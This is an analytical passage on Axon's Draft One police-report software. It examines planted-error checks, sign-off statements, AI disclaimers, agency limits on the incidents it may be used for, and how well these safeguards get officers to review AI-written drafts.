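The setting is called "Intentionally insert obvious errors for removal". In its May 2026 guide, Axon gives four examples, including a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a convict who has to walk the plank in a community pool. Stanley mentions another, in which a flying squirrel enters the scene. The setting seems to have changed little in a year, since Axon's May 2025 guide has the same instructions to officers, word for word.

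The preview is clean, so in the drill incident the officer would first see a planted error after moving the draft into her report:

> I responded to the hardware store and spoke with the clerk. The clerk reported seeing the customer put a cordless drill in his bag. It was unanimously decided that rock-paper-scissors would determine the suspect's fate. The customer denied trying to steal the drill. I made no arrest.

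The officer has to delete the planted sentence about rock-paper-scissors, but the software does not require her to edit the sentence about what the clerk saw, which is also false because the transcript has dropped the "n't" again.

The software appears to insert silly sentences into every draft. Axon's guide says that the errors go in "throughout a draft" and describes no option for setting how often they appear. The Summit County Sheriff's Office in Utah tried Draft One with six deputies for 90 days, and Sergeant Skyler Talbot said that the setting put obvious errors into every report, according to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Stanley writes that the software inserts the sentences "randomly", which probably refers to the choice of sentences and where they appear, not to which drafts get them. Axon does not say how many errors go into each draft.

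If the officer leaves a planted error in, she can't submit the report or copy the draft into another company's records system. Removing the error does not count toward Axon's minimum-edit rule. The guide does not explain how the software checks that an error is gone. If it searches for the exact sentence it added, an officer who changed one word might get past the check with most of the nonsense still in her report.

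### Who finds out about a missed error

As far as Axon's guide shows, nobody records how readily officers catch the planted errors. In 2025, EFF found that Axon's system logged only three actions involving Draft One: requesting a draft, signing the statement and changing the settings. The 2026 guide adds entries for generating, downloading and deleting drafts, but none for planted errors. If one officer spots an error immediately and another tries to submit the report three times before finding it, their logs will look the same, so a supervisor couldn't use them to tell which officer needs more training.

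Axon's option to keep the original draft doesn't help, because the stored copy contains only what the language model wrote, not the errors the software plants afterwards. The copy could even mislead an investigator. If a planted sentence somehow reached a final report, it would be missing from the original, so a comparison would suggest that the officer had written it. The investigator would have to check the settings log to see whether planted errors were turned on at the time.

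A Utah bill, the Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required police agencies to post online whether they use a setting that "inserts obvious errors" and whether employees can turn it off. The Senate passed the bill 28–0 in February, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows the House returning it in March, with no date on which the House passed it or it became law. The required postings would not have shown how often officers missed the errors.

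### False threats at the airport

Airports have long used more realistic planted errors. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she thinks she has seen a threat. She then sees a message that the threat was artificial, or that she missed one, and the system records the result, which airports can use to assess individual screeners. The false images also make threats appear more often, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

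The 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues suggests that making targets more common can help. In their experiments, 125 newly trained American airport screeners searched simulated bags in five rounds. In the first three rounds, no more than 5 percent of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained one, and the screeners learned whether each answer was right. The fifth round was like the first three. The screeners detected the largest share of threats in the fourth round, and they did better in the fifth than in the first three.

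The study doesn't show whether the improvement came from seeing more threats, getting feedback or having more practice, but it makes it plausible that an officer who finds something wrong in every draft will stay more alert than one who rarely does. But the screeners were looking for threats in every round, so finding the frequent ones was good practice for finding the rare ones. An officer who looks for squirrels in a draft is practicing a different search from the one that would find a missing "n't".

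### Attention checks in surveys

Survey researchers use attention checks to identify people who answer without reading. A questionnaire might include an item that tells respondents to select "strongly disagree". In *Instructional Manipulation Checks* (2009), Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko used a question that seemed to be about sports, but the instructions above it told people to ignore the question and click on the title.

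Researchers often exclude answers from people who fail such a check, but Draft One lets an officer retry until she passes and then accepts the whole report.

However, an attention check may also change how people behave. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap!*, found that people did better on tricky reasoning questions if they had completed an attention check first, apparently because it made them think harder about what came next. A planted error might have a similar effect on an officer, especially the first few times. By her two hundredth draft, she would know what planted errors look like, and they might no longer make her suspicious of the rest of the draft.

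### Estimating the errors that remain

Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones they have missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method in the early 1970s. Engineers add known errors to a program, have testers look for errors of any kind, and count how many of each they find. If the testers find 80 percent of the planted errors, the engineers assume that they have also found about 80 percent of the real ones. The formula is:

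**Total real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found**

Suppose an agency plants 200 absurd sentences across a batch of drafts. Its officers catch 190 of them, or 95 percent, and also correct 38 real errors. The formula gives 38 ÷ 0.95 = 40 real errors in total, so the agency concludes that only two are left.

But absurd sentences are much easier to spot than most real errors. If officers catch only half of the real errors, the 38 they corrected came from a total of 76, and another 38 are still in the final reports. The agency's estimate of 2 missed errors would be too low by a factor of 19, even though its arithmetic was correct. The table shows how the number of missed errors changes with the real catch rate, which the agency doesn't know. In every row, officers have corrected 38 real errors and caught 95 percent of the planted ones, so the formula always gives a total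 of 40.

| Share of real errors caught | Actual total | Actually missed | Missed according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 76% | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| 50% | 76 | 38 | 2 |
| 25% | 152 | 114 | 2 |

The estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-written text, so they might catch more or fewer errors at work. Still, few of them would probably miss a planted sentence about a spy network of squirrels.

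Draft One also doesn't let an officer finish until every planted error is gone, so the share found is always 100 percent. The formula would give a total of 38 real errors and none missed. To get a usable figure, Axon would have to record how many planted errors remained in the text when the officer first tried to submit it. An agency would also need someone to separate the corrections in her edits from changes of style. Even then, the estimate would not cover omissions such as the customer's receipt, because the planted errors are all additions.

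### The officer who became a frog

The frog draft contained the same kind of error by accident. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* attributes the draft to Heber City, citing a police sergeant there, but it may have come from somewhere else. The story spread widely after that report in December 2025.

Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had told the city council a very similar story in late October. According to Park Record, he had heard it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version, the film on the television was something like *Harry Potter*, not *The Princess and the Frog*, and the draft also included a magic book that granted wishes. Heber City's trial didn't begin until early November, so it can't have been the source of his story. Either frogs appeared in drafts at two Utah departments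 within a few weeks of each other, or reporters and police mistakenly attributed West Jordan's incident to Heber City.

It is also unclear which product wrote the draft. FOX 13 News does not say which of Heber City's two trial products it was, but Tangermann names Draft One in *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed*. That would fit the West Jordan version, since KSL's *AI revolution* describes a trial of Draft One there.

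Sever's account is more useful for judging planted errors because he described what it was like to read the draft. He thought it really looked like an officer's work until he reached the frog. He hadn't been at the incident, but he didn't need to have been there to know that an officer hadn't become a frog. Catching that error therefore shows that someone read and understood the sentence, but not that they compared the rest of the draft with a recording or could have spotted an error that required knowing what had happened.

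The rest of that draft needed more checking than usual, because if the software could mistake one line of a film for part of the police call, it could mistake others too. A line such as "I told you I'd get you for this" would look plausible in a police report.

Planted errors could make such warnings easier to miss. Without them, an officer who finds a frog in her draft will probably wonder how it got there, remember the television and look for other lines from the film. But if her agency plants nonsense in every draft, she may assume the frog was planted too, delete it and move on.

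Sever still approved of the software after the frog error, even though his department had the planted-error feature turned off during its trial. In May 2026, he told KPCW (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026) that the AI-drafted reports he had reviewed were better than what officers had been writing before.

### Is skimming enough?

An officer can pass the check without reading closely. Words such as "squirrels" and "rock-paper-scissors" stand out in a report about a cordless drill, so she can skim the page and delete whatever looks silly. She could also try to submit the report first and look for nonsense only if the software blocks her. The clean preview adds another shortcut, because if she has read the draft there, carefully or not, she knows that the only new material in the report is what the software planted.

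The check rules out the worst case, in which an officer submits a draft without looking at it. Deleting placeholders and typing a name are less effective at this, because a visible cue shows the officer where to click. Skimming for the planted sentence may also turn up a misspelled name or a wrong address, and if several planted errors are spread through the draft, she has to look at most of it. But the setting only tests whether she has looked at the draft, which she can do without comparing it with anything.

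Finding the nonsense could also make an officer less careful afterwards. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. The software checks only that its own additions are gone, but an officer who has deleted the squirrels and submitted her report without an error message might feel that it has confirmed her work. Researchers could test this by giving officers drafts that contain the same plausible errors, with and without absurd ones, and comparing how many plausible errors they catch.

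### Could nonsense reach the official record?

Axon responds that the software blocks the report until the officer has removed every planted error. But such blocks can fail. EFF (2025) reported a bug in Frederick in which a guardrail failed. If that guardrail was the check for planted errors, nonsense could have gone into a final report.

A nonsense sentence about a squirrel left in a report would probably do little direct harm to a defendant, since no prosecutor would rely on it. It would be much worse for the officer, who would have signed a statement that she had reviewed the report in detail. A defense lawyer could use the sentence to question everything else she had written. Some defendants might benefit, because the sentence would be unusually clear proof that nobody had reviewed the report. But it would be strange for an agency to rely on the safeguard's failure to find out which officers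 don't read their drafts.

### The cost to officers

Axon's chief executive has acknowledged that feedback on the setting was "not-great" and that most agencies were saying they wouldn't use it. Officers might dislike it because it deliberately adds mistakes to their paperwork, when the tool was bought to reduce that paperwork. Some may also find it insulting to have to prove that they have read the draft.

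The best account of the setting in practice comes from Summit County, where Talbot told Park Record that it forced deputies to check the report for accuracy and make corrections before they could continue. He considered it necessary if the office was going to use Draft One at all. But with the setting on, the time savings were smaller, and the office decided the software wasn't worth paying for.

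This is some evidence that the setting works better than its critics expect. Deleting a planted sentence takes a few seconds, so if deputies lost a noticeable amount of time, they were probably doing more than deleting those sentences. But Talbot was giving his impression of six deputies. The office didn't publish how long they spent on each draft or how many real errors they corrected, and they may have spent some of the time looking for the last planted sentence.

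If Talbot is right, the complaint about lost time is about having to review the draft, which takes time whether or not it contains planted nonsense. An agency could fairly reply that looking for planted errors is an inefficient use of that time. A deputy who spends two minutes looking for them could instead replay the part of the recording where the clerk describes what he saw.

### Subtler planted errors

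The Federation of American Scientists suspects that Axon's planted errors are less effective because they are so unlike real ones, though it says this needs testing. It proposes planting errors of the kind that AI is likely to make and monitoring whether officers correct them. A few officers who often missed them might need more training, but if most officers did, the agency would have a wider problem.

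The Carnegie Mellon project provides a good model for such an error. In one assault case, the researchers told the AI that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, without giving a reason, and the AI's report stated that the victim had refused to go. An officer could catch a planted sentence like that only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording. Her catch rate would therefore be a much better measure of her review than her catch rate for nonsense sentences, and the seeding formula would give a more believable estimate.

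It would also mean planting a plausible false statement about a real person in a draft police report. If the sentence survived, it could affect a charging decision or a plea, and readers would have no reason to doubt it. Even a trivial falsehood could cause trouble. The federation quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who testifies that such a report is accurate will be wrong, and defense lawyers can bring that up in her later cases.

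Software could reduce the danger by removing planted errors the officer missed, showing them to her and recording the result, much as airport systems do. This should usually work because the software has a record of the sentences it added. It would be less reliable if the officer had reworded a planted sentence, combined it with a true one or added details to support it. The officer may also remember a planted sentence after the software removes it. Spearing and colleagues found that false information in an AI-generated report impaired people's memory of an incident, and an officer who has read a planted sentence saying that the victim refused treatment may later testify to it in good faith.

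Agencies could avoid most of these risks by using subtle errors only in exercises. An officer could review a draft about a staged call she had attended, or about one of her own old cases, in a system that can't send anything to the official record. The agency would then know which errors she had missed. But she would know it was a test, and would probably read more carefully than she does at the end of a night shift. The agency would still learn how well she can review a draft when she tries, which is more than it can learn from whether she deleted a nonsense sentence.

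## Sign-off statements and AI disclaimers

After the officer has dealt with the placeholders and any planted errors, she has to sign a statement. This sign-off binds the officer, while a disclaimer informs the people who read her report. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Axon's default disclaimer repeats the statement she signs.

### What the officer signs and what readers see

The sign-off appears when the officer submits the report or copies the finished draft into another company's records system. Axon's March 2026 guide describes a prompt to review the draft once more, followed by a box where she types her name. In the default wording, she acknowledges using Draft One and declares that she has "reviewed the report in detail" and made any necessary edits. She also declares that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection" and that she is willing to testify to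 its accuracy.

An officer who signs the statement is vouching that the report matches her memory, not that it matches the recording. If the draft describes a hardware store clerk as an eyewitness, and she no longer remembers exactly what he told her, she can sign in good faith even if the recording contradicts the draft.

An agency that turns on a disclaimer footer can write its own text or use the default, Axon's standard sign-off statement. The software adds the footer to the draft automatically, so the default statement that the officer has reviewed the report in detail appears before she has started reviewing it. The default footer uses Axon's wording even if the agency has written its own sign-off, so readers see a different statement from the one the officer signs.

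The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida tells deputies in training that they must include a footer. The footer's text, which EFF published in 2025, is close to Axon's default, but specifies that the report came "from a digital recording" and omits the words "in detail". In the settings that EFF obtained, police in Campbell, California, had selected both the default sign-off and the default footer, so the same statement served as both.

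### Does signing make people more honest?

The best-known study of signed declarations is *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues (2012). In one field experiment, customers of an American car insurer reported their odometer readings on a form and signed an honesty statement at either the top or the bottom. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty because higher mileage can raise premiums. Government agencies began moving signatures to the top of their forms.

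The finding did not replicate. In *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020), Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and colleagues, including all five original researchers, reported five new experiments with 4,559 people and a direct replication with another 1,235. Signing first had no effect on honesty in any of them. In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the customers' mileage was spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, unlike real mileage. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

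These studies remove the best-known reason to think Axon could make officers more honest just by moving the sign-off to the start. They don't show that signatures are useless, because they compared signing early with signing late.

*Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), is a better test of whether promises reduce dishonesty. In the study, 21,506 people played a game in which they could earn more by underreporting their income for tax. Some first made one of 21 honesty pledges, and others made none. Ten pledges increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. The wording of a sign-off may therefore matter, and agencies that rewrite Axon's statement have no evidence about which version works best.

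But the players knew their true income and had to decide whether to lie about it, whereas an officer who overlooks a missing "n't" isn't lying. A well-worded pledge might discourage her from knowingly keeping a false sentence that helps her, such as one justifying a search, but being honest won't lead her to correct an error she hasn't noticed.

### Does signing make people read?

Research on click-through consent is closer to this question, because people who click "I agree" often confirm that they have read something. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

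For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93 percent agreed to them. Nearly everyone missed a clause that required handing over a first-born child as payment.

Police officers probably read their reports much more often than customers read terms of service. Ignoring terms of service is fairly sensible, since they are long and customers can't negotiate them. A 400-word report takes about two minutes to read, describes something the officer attended, and could embarrass her in court. Little can therefore be inferred from the studies about how many officers sign without reading, but they are a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence that the officer read the report.

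Higher stakes don't always solve the problem either. During the American foreclosure crisis, an employee of GMAC Mortgage admitted that he had signed thousands of affidavits a month without checking the facts he was swearing to. His workload made proper review impossible. An officer with several reports to finish before the end of her shift faces a milder form of the same pressure.

Some evidence also favors promises. In the 1970s, Charles Cannell and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked health interview respondents to sign an agreement to give accurate and complete answers. Those who signed generally gave fuller and more precise answers, and more often consulted records and other outside sources. This is encouraging because it concerns effort as well as honesty. However, they signed before doing most of the work. Officers using Draft One sign when they believe they have finished,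 so the prompt to review the draft again comes when they least want to do it.

Axon could cheaply test the effect of having some officers promise, before they see the draft, to compare each statement with their memory or the recording. It could then measure how often they replay footage and how many known errors they catch. The failed replications concerned honesty on forms, so they don't rule out an effect on how much effort officers put into checking.

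### The case for a signature

On its product page, Axon presents the sign-off as a continuation of existing practice, noting that many officers already phone in their reports and then sign off on their accuracy. The comparison is reasonable as far as responsibility goes. But an officer who dictates a report has chosen the facts and most of the words herself, and mainly needs to check for mishearings. With Draft One, she also has to check what the software selected, what it left out and which sentences it composed.

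The best argument for the sign-off is that it keeps officers from using the AI as an excuse. In its review of 2025, EFF warned that an officer whose testimony contradicts her report could claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part. If she has signed a statement that the report matches her recollection, she is responsible for that part whoever wrote it. Axon's log keeps the full text of the statement, so she can't easily dispute what she agreed to. The sign-off is useful even if she never read the draft, because it gives a defendant or a disciplinary board a named person to hold accountable.

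It is less clear that signing deters carelessness. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. A signature makes the consequences of a false report more serious for the officer, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to find the error.

### The King County objection

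Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, argued that even a conscientious officer could sign a false report. GeekWire published the memo that Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the prosecutor's office, sent to local police in September 2024. Clark wrote that officers must edit the narrative and declare under penalty of perjury that it is accurate, but that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review." He cited the report that placed an absent officer at the scene. The office refused to accept any narrative produced with AI.

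Clark gave no figures showing that AI adds to the small mistakes officers already make. But an officer can usually explain her own mistake, while she may have no idea why the AI included a colleague who stayed at the station in her report.

An officer who swears to a report she hasn't read could be in more legal trouble than she expects. Perjury generally requires a person to know that a statement is false, so an honest oversight doesn't normally qualify. But Washington and California both treat an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood.

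An officer could also damage her career even without a conviction. American prosecutors have to tell the defense about evidence that undermines an officer's credibility, under a rule named after the 1963 case *Brady v. Maryland*. Clark worried that officers would face such disclosures with no way to show they had overlooked an error rather than lied, because Draft One kept no copy of what the AI had written.

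Axon's newer option to keep the original draft partly addresses this objection. If the absent colleague appears in the original, the officer can show that she didn't invent him. But the same document could also prove that she was careless, because it would show that she left him in despite signing a statement that she had reviewed the report in detail.

Axon gave GeekWire its usual reply that officers review every report and remain responsible for it. This doesn't address Clark's concern. He accepted that officers would review the reports but worried that they would miss some errors.

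### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer can prompt someone else to look for an error, though it can't correct one. Suppose prosecutors charge the customer with trying to steal the drill. His lawyer sees the footer, asks for the recording and the original draft, and hears the clerk say he didn't see the customer put the drill in his bag. Without the footer, the lawyer might have assumed the officer had written down what she heard.

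The lawyer still has to check the report, because the disclaimer applies to all of it and doesn't identify which sentences came from the software. Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, notes that more than 95 percent of criminal cases end in plea bargains, which leaves lawyers little occasion to check. A public defender with a heavy caseload may notice the disclaimer on many reports but have time to follow up on only a few.

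Labels can also make readers distrust accurate text. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The labels made people rate both true and false headlines as less accurate. Lawyers have more expertise than the participants and can obtain the recording, but a judge who gave less weight to every labeled report would also discount the accurate ones.

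### Finding the reports again

Disclaimers also make AI-assisted reports searchable. In 2025, EFF asked police agencies for reports written with Draft One. Staff in Palm Beach County searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, didn't require a disclaimer, and replied that they couldn't produce a list because the reports were "not searchable".

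The difference would matter if, for example, Axon discovered that a software update had been dropping words like "not" from transcripts for a month. Palm Beach could find the affected reports in minutes, but with no other list, Lafayette would have had to search its officers' logs one at a time. Axon has said that its safeguards make the use of AI "visible at every stage", but in Lafayette even the agency itself could not tell from its final reports whether AI had been used.

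A police sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, told Axon that the department could isolate its AI-assisted reports while the automatic disclaimer was on, but not after the department turned it off. Axon was tracking the reports internally and sent Frederick a spreadsheet of them.

Axon has since made the search easier. In May 2025, probably after Lafayette had replied, its guide introduced a way to list many officers' use of the software at once in Axon Evidence, and the 2026 version also covers Axon Records. An agency that pastes its drafts into another company's system would still have to match the listed recordings to its final reports. Searching the reports for a keyword in the footer avoids that work but misses any report whose footer the officer deleted.

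Even when an agency can find the reports, people outside it may not read them. EFF cut its requests to Palm Beach and Lake Havasu City, Arizona, to ten reports after seeing the estimated cost. In Campbell, the footer doesn't help the public because California exempts police reports from release. Palm Beach allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, so defense lawyers have probably seen few of its 3,000 disclaimers.

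### Where the law requires both

By late 2026, Utah and California required both a disclaimer and a sign-off, leaving agencies there no choice. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires authors to certify that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy. California's law goes further, since officers must verify that the facts are true and correct, and the report must name the AI program (AGORA, *California SB 524*). *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) says the law took effect in January 2026. In either state, an officer could still delete Axon's footer.

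## Agency rules on minor incidents and supervisor checks

A scope limit can stop the software from writing a draft at all, whereas sign-offs and disclaimers apply only after it has written one. When Axon launched Draft One in April 2024, the default setting restricted drafts to minor incidents and charges, and excluded felonies and incidents with an arrest. Axon told Police Magazine that agencies could gain experience on less severe reports before expanding, and that the default still covered the overwhelming majority of the reports officers submit.

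### What the default blocks

According to Axon's March 2026 guide, an administrator can block drafts for any of 12 incident types, any of four charge levels, and all incidents with an arrest. The default still blocks only felonies and arrests. It blocks none of the incident types, not even "Violent Crime" or "Sexual Offense", so the software can draft reports on more than minor incidents. For example, if an officer attends a domestic dispute, makes no arrest and enters the charge as a misdemeanor, the software will write the draft unless her agency has blocked domestic disputes.

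Some incidents that lead to no charge are also highly sensitive. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes how the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched a national network of license plate cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy with a pill. A sergeant used Draft One for his report, which noted that Texas law allowed no criminal charge against her. If he entered no charge and no arrest, Axon's default would have allowed the draft.

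The software cannot verify these entries, and Axon's safeguard against a false one is a log. The log records the entries with every request, so a supervisor can see that the software blocked an officer, who then changed the category and got a draft. But an officer correcting an honest mistake leaves the same record, and one who enters the wrong category the first time is never blocked. To find such an officer, the agency would have to compare its logs with its arrest and charging records, for example by looking for bookings among the incidents that officers entered as "no arrest".

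### Where agencies draw the line

*Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press story from August 2024, described two approaches. Oklahoma City restricted AI-drafted reports to cases with "no arrests, no felonies, no violent crimes", in the words of police captain Jason Bussert. Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, let all their officers use Draft One on any kind of case, although Fort Collins officers found that it worked badly in the noisy downtown bar district.

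Oklahoma City still had its limit in January 2025, according to the COPS Office (2025), the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing. Bussert said the police department had consulted the district attorneys for the four counties it covers and a representative of the federal prosecutor's office. Half liked the tool, while the others wanted to see how defense lawyers attacked the reports in court. The limit makes that hard to see, because incidents without an arrest seldom reach a courtroom.

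Police in Boulder, Colorado, began using Draft One in January 2024 for crimes such as shoplifting and theft, then extended it to all crimes, including violent felonies. Boulder Reporting Lab (2024) reported that police chief Stephen Redfearn said the district attorney's office had requested the change. The department's September 2024 policy also allows Draft One for warrant affidavits, the sworn statements that police use to ask a judge for permission to search or arrest someone. The wider rule lets officers use the software on reports that may need the most correction, since the department lists serious crimes, chaotic incidents and extended interviews among the situations in which drafts can be worse.

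Other agencies' rules fall in between. Miller's *Can AI help police do their jobs?* reported that in early 2025, Fresno, California, used the software only for misdemeanors and excluded domestic violence and resisting arrest. Axon's settings have a box for domestic disputes but none for resisting arrest, so unless Fresno blocked all arrests, it relied on officers to follow the second exclusion. Government Technology's *Police in St. Paul, Minn., Implement First AI Use Policy* reported that in Minnesota in late 2025, Eagan used Draft One for non-felony offenses, while Bloomington and Brooklyn Park each had 15 officers testing it on misdemeanors.

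Two large California departments went further. The San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* forbids officers to use AI for documents they must swear are true, such as incident reports and warrants, though the chief can suspend the ban on using AI for reports to allow a pilot program. San Diego's department told its officers in December 2025 that it authorized no AI tools for report writing, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*.

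Some prosecutors have pushed to loosen the limits, and others to tighten them. Boulder's prosecutors asked for wider use, while the county attorneys for Dakota and Hennepin in Minnesota, who mainly handle felonies, refused Draft One reports in late 2025. *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (Daily Press, 2026) reports that Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has warned police chiefs that AI errors can jeopardize cases and is writing a policy for the county's departments.

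Officers sometimes use the software only for small cases because it handles those better. Eagan lieutenant Nate Tennessen explained in MPR News' *Here's how one Twin Cities police department is using AI* (2025) that drafts were limited to 850 words. In a complex case, he said, the software would condense the account and might emphasize different facts than the officer would, which made it more trouble than it was worth.

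Limits built into Draft One also can't stop an officer from using other software. In a misconduct inquiry by the Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025), one officer recalled a colleague asking whether he was interested in using ChatGPT to write his force report.

### Do errors matter less in minor cases?

The case for limiting the software to minor incidents is that errors in those reports do less harm, and that officers can learn the tool before using it for serious incidents. But errors in minor cases are also less likely to be discovered because, as Ferguson argues, a plea bargain may end the case before anyone checks the report.

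Suppose the officer in the drill incident gives the customer a ticket for misdemeanor theft and lets him go. Depending on how her agency classifies a ticket, she may be able to enter "no arrest". The draft wrongly states that the clerk saw him put the drill in his bag. A prosecutor reads it and offers a small fine in return for a guilty plea. The customer has already missed a day's work to come to court, so he accepts. Nobody plays the recording, and he now has a theft conviction that employers may see.

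Suppose two men fight outside a bar and one breaks the other's jaw. One says "I swung first", but the transcript attributes the words to the other. This is a felony case, so a detective interviews both men, and the prosecutor and the defense lawyer have good reason to watch the footage. They will probably find the error, but by then a judge may have relied on the report to keep the wrong man in jail.

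Some invented figures show where the two arguments conflict. Suppose an agency writes ten shoplifting reports for every assault report, and errors are equally common in both. Ninety percent of the errors in shoplifting cases survive until the case ends, compared with 30 percent in assault cases, but a surviving error does ten times as much harm in an assault case. Counting the harm from one surviving shoplifting error as 1, the expected harm is:

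- 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for each faulty shoplifting report
- 0.3 × 10 = 3 for each faulty assault report

Excluding assaults would prevent only a quarter of the total harm. Each faulty assault report is more dangerous, as the limit's supporters say, but there are ten faulty shoplifting reports for each one, with a combined harm of 9.

This assumes that every shoplifting report leads to a prosecution. If only one in five does, and the others do no harm, the figure for shoplifting falls from 9 to 1.8, and excluding assaults prevents most of the harm. So the dispute depends heavily on how many eligible reports end up in court. Ferguson's argument is a reason to prefer a limit like Palm Beach County's, which allowed Draft One only when there was no criminal charge, over one that excludes only felonies. It is not a reason to let officers use AI for felonies.

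Tennessen offered a different defense, telling MPR News that police reports are "really just notes" and that the evidence is what officers say in court. That argument holds for cases that go to trial, but a defendant who pleads guilty never hears the officer testify, so the report may be all that anyone relied on.

Fresno's police chief, Mindy Casto, told Miller that she wanted to master the software before using it for more serious crimes. This is reasonable, since officers can learn to narrate what they see and fill in placeholders on minor calls. But if most of those calls are quiet and simple, officers may learn to trust the drafts more than they should in a chaotic assault. Few people look for errors in minor reports, so officers get little feedback, and an agency that has noticed no problems may have missed them. Before allowing the software for more serious incidents, the agency could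 compare a random sample of its minor reports with the recordings.

Incident severity may not be the best basis for limiting AI-drafted reports. Morgan Kunz, who runs the criminal division of the Hennepin County Attorney's Office, told Government Technology that officers need to explain why they decided to arrest someone, search them or use force. In Kunz's view, AI that works from the audio creates a justification after the fact. This objection applies equally to a search that finds a small amount of drugs and one that finds a body. Axon's default excludes arrests, but its settings have no box for searches or force, so an agency that accepted Kunz's argument would have to write its own rule and rely on officers to follow it.

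### When a minor incident becomes serious

An officer may classify an incident correctly and still end up with an AI-assisted report in a felony case. Suppose the customer pushed past the clerk on his way out. The officer enters the incident as a misdemeanor with no arrest, generates a draft and submits her report. Two days later, a doctor finds that the clerk has a broken wrist, and prosecutors consider a robbery charge.

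The software checked her entries when she requested the draft, and Axon's guide describes no second check if the charge changes. In Eagan, such a change could also move the case from the city attorney, who handles misdemeanors, to the Dakota County Attorney's Office. In late 2025, the city attorney accepted Draft One reports, but the county office was still considering whether to accept them.

The officer could write a new report without AI, but she has already read the draft. If the draft contained a false statement, she may now remember that statement as true, as people did in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. A better rule would require someone to compare the existing report with the recording as soon as the charge becomes more serious. If the agency had kept the original draft, that person could also see which statements the software had written.

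Incidents with several officers are another difficulty. If one officer arrests a customer while another interviews a store clerk, the second might enter "no arrest" because she didn't make one, even though her report could be the main evidence against the customer. An agency can avoid this by telling officers to answer based on the whole incident, not just their own part.

### Training and footage

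The Sacramento Police Department lets employees use its AI systems only "after they have received proper training". The content of that training matters more than attendance. Before Oklahoma City began using Draft One, its officers compared their own reports with AI versions. Detective Jason Lucas told the COPS Office that about half the AI reports needed no changes and the rest needed missing information added. He recommends an exercise in which someone acts out a scene and officers write a report by hand before seeing the software's version.

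This is a good design, because each officer has her own account to check the draft against. But officers who see that half the drafts need no changes may conclude that checking is usually a waste of time. Trainers could add a few drafts with plausible errors and show officers which errors they missed. Small agencies may struggle to design such exercises themselves. The Federation of American Scientists notes that about three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so have very few IT professionals.

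Requiring a check against the recording would address errors more directly. St. Paul, Minnesota, has such a rule for a simpler tool, an AI transcriber for interviews. Investigators must listen to the video and correct the transcript before including it in a report. In late 2025, the department had no short-term plan to use Draft One. Its rule is easier to follow than one for patrol officers would be, because an interview room is quiet and the investigator only has to check that the words match.

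An agency could keep most of the time saved by requiring patrol officers to replay only the passages behind statements that support a charge, a search or the use of force. In the drill incident, the officer would replay the clerk's account, which takes less than a minute and would reveal the missing "n't". She would still need to remember the receipt or watch more of the video. The agency would also have to make sure her user role lets her view footage.

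### What a supervisor can detect

Axon emphasizes that after an officer submits a report, supervisors, report clerks and other staff review it further and approve it. Human-written reports go through much the same process, so this review is more an existing safeguard applied to AI-drafted reports than an additional one.

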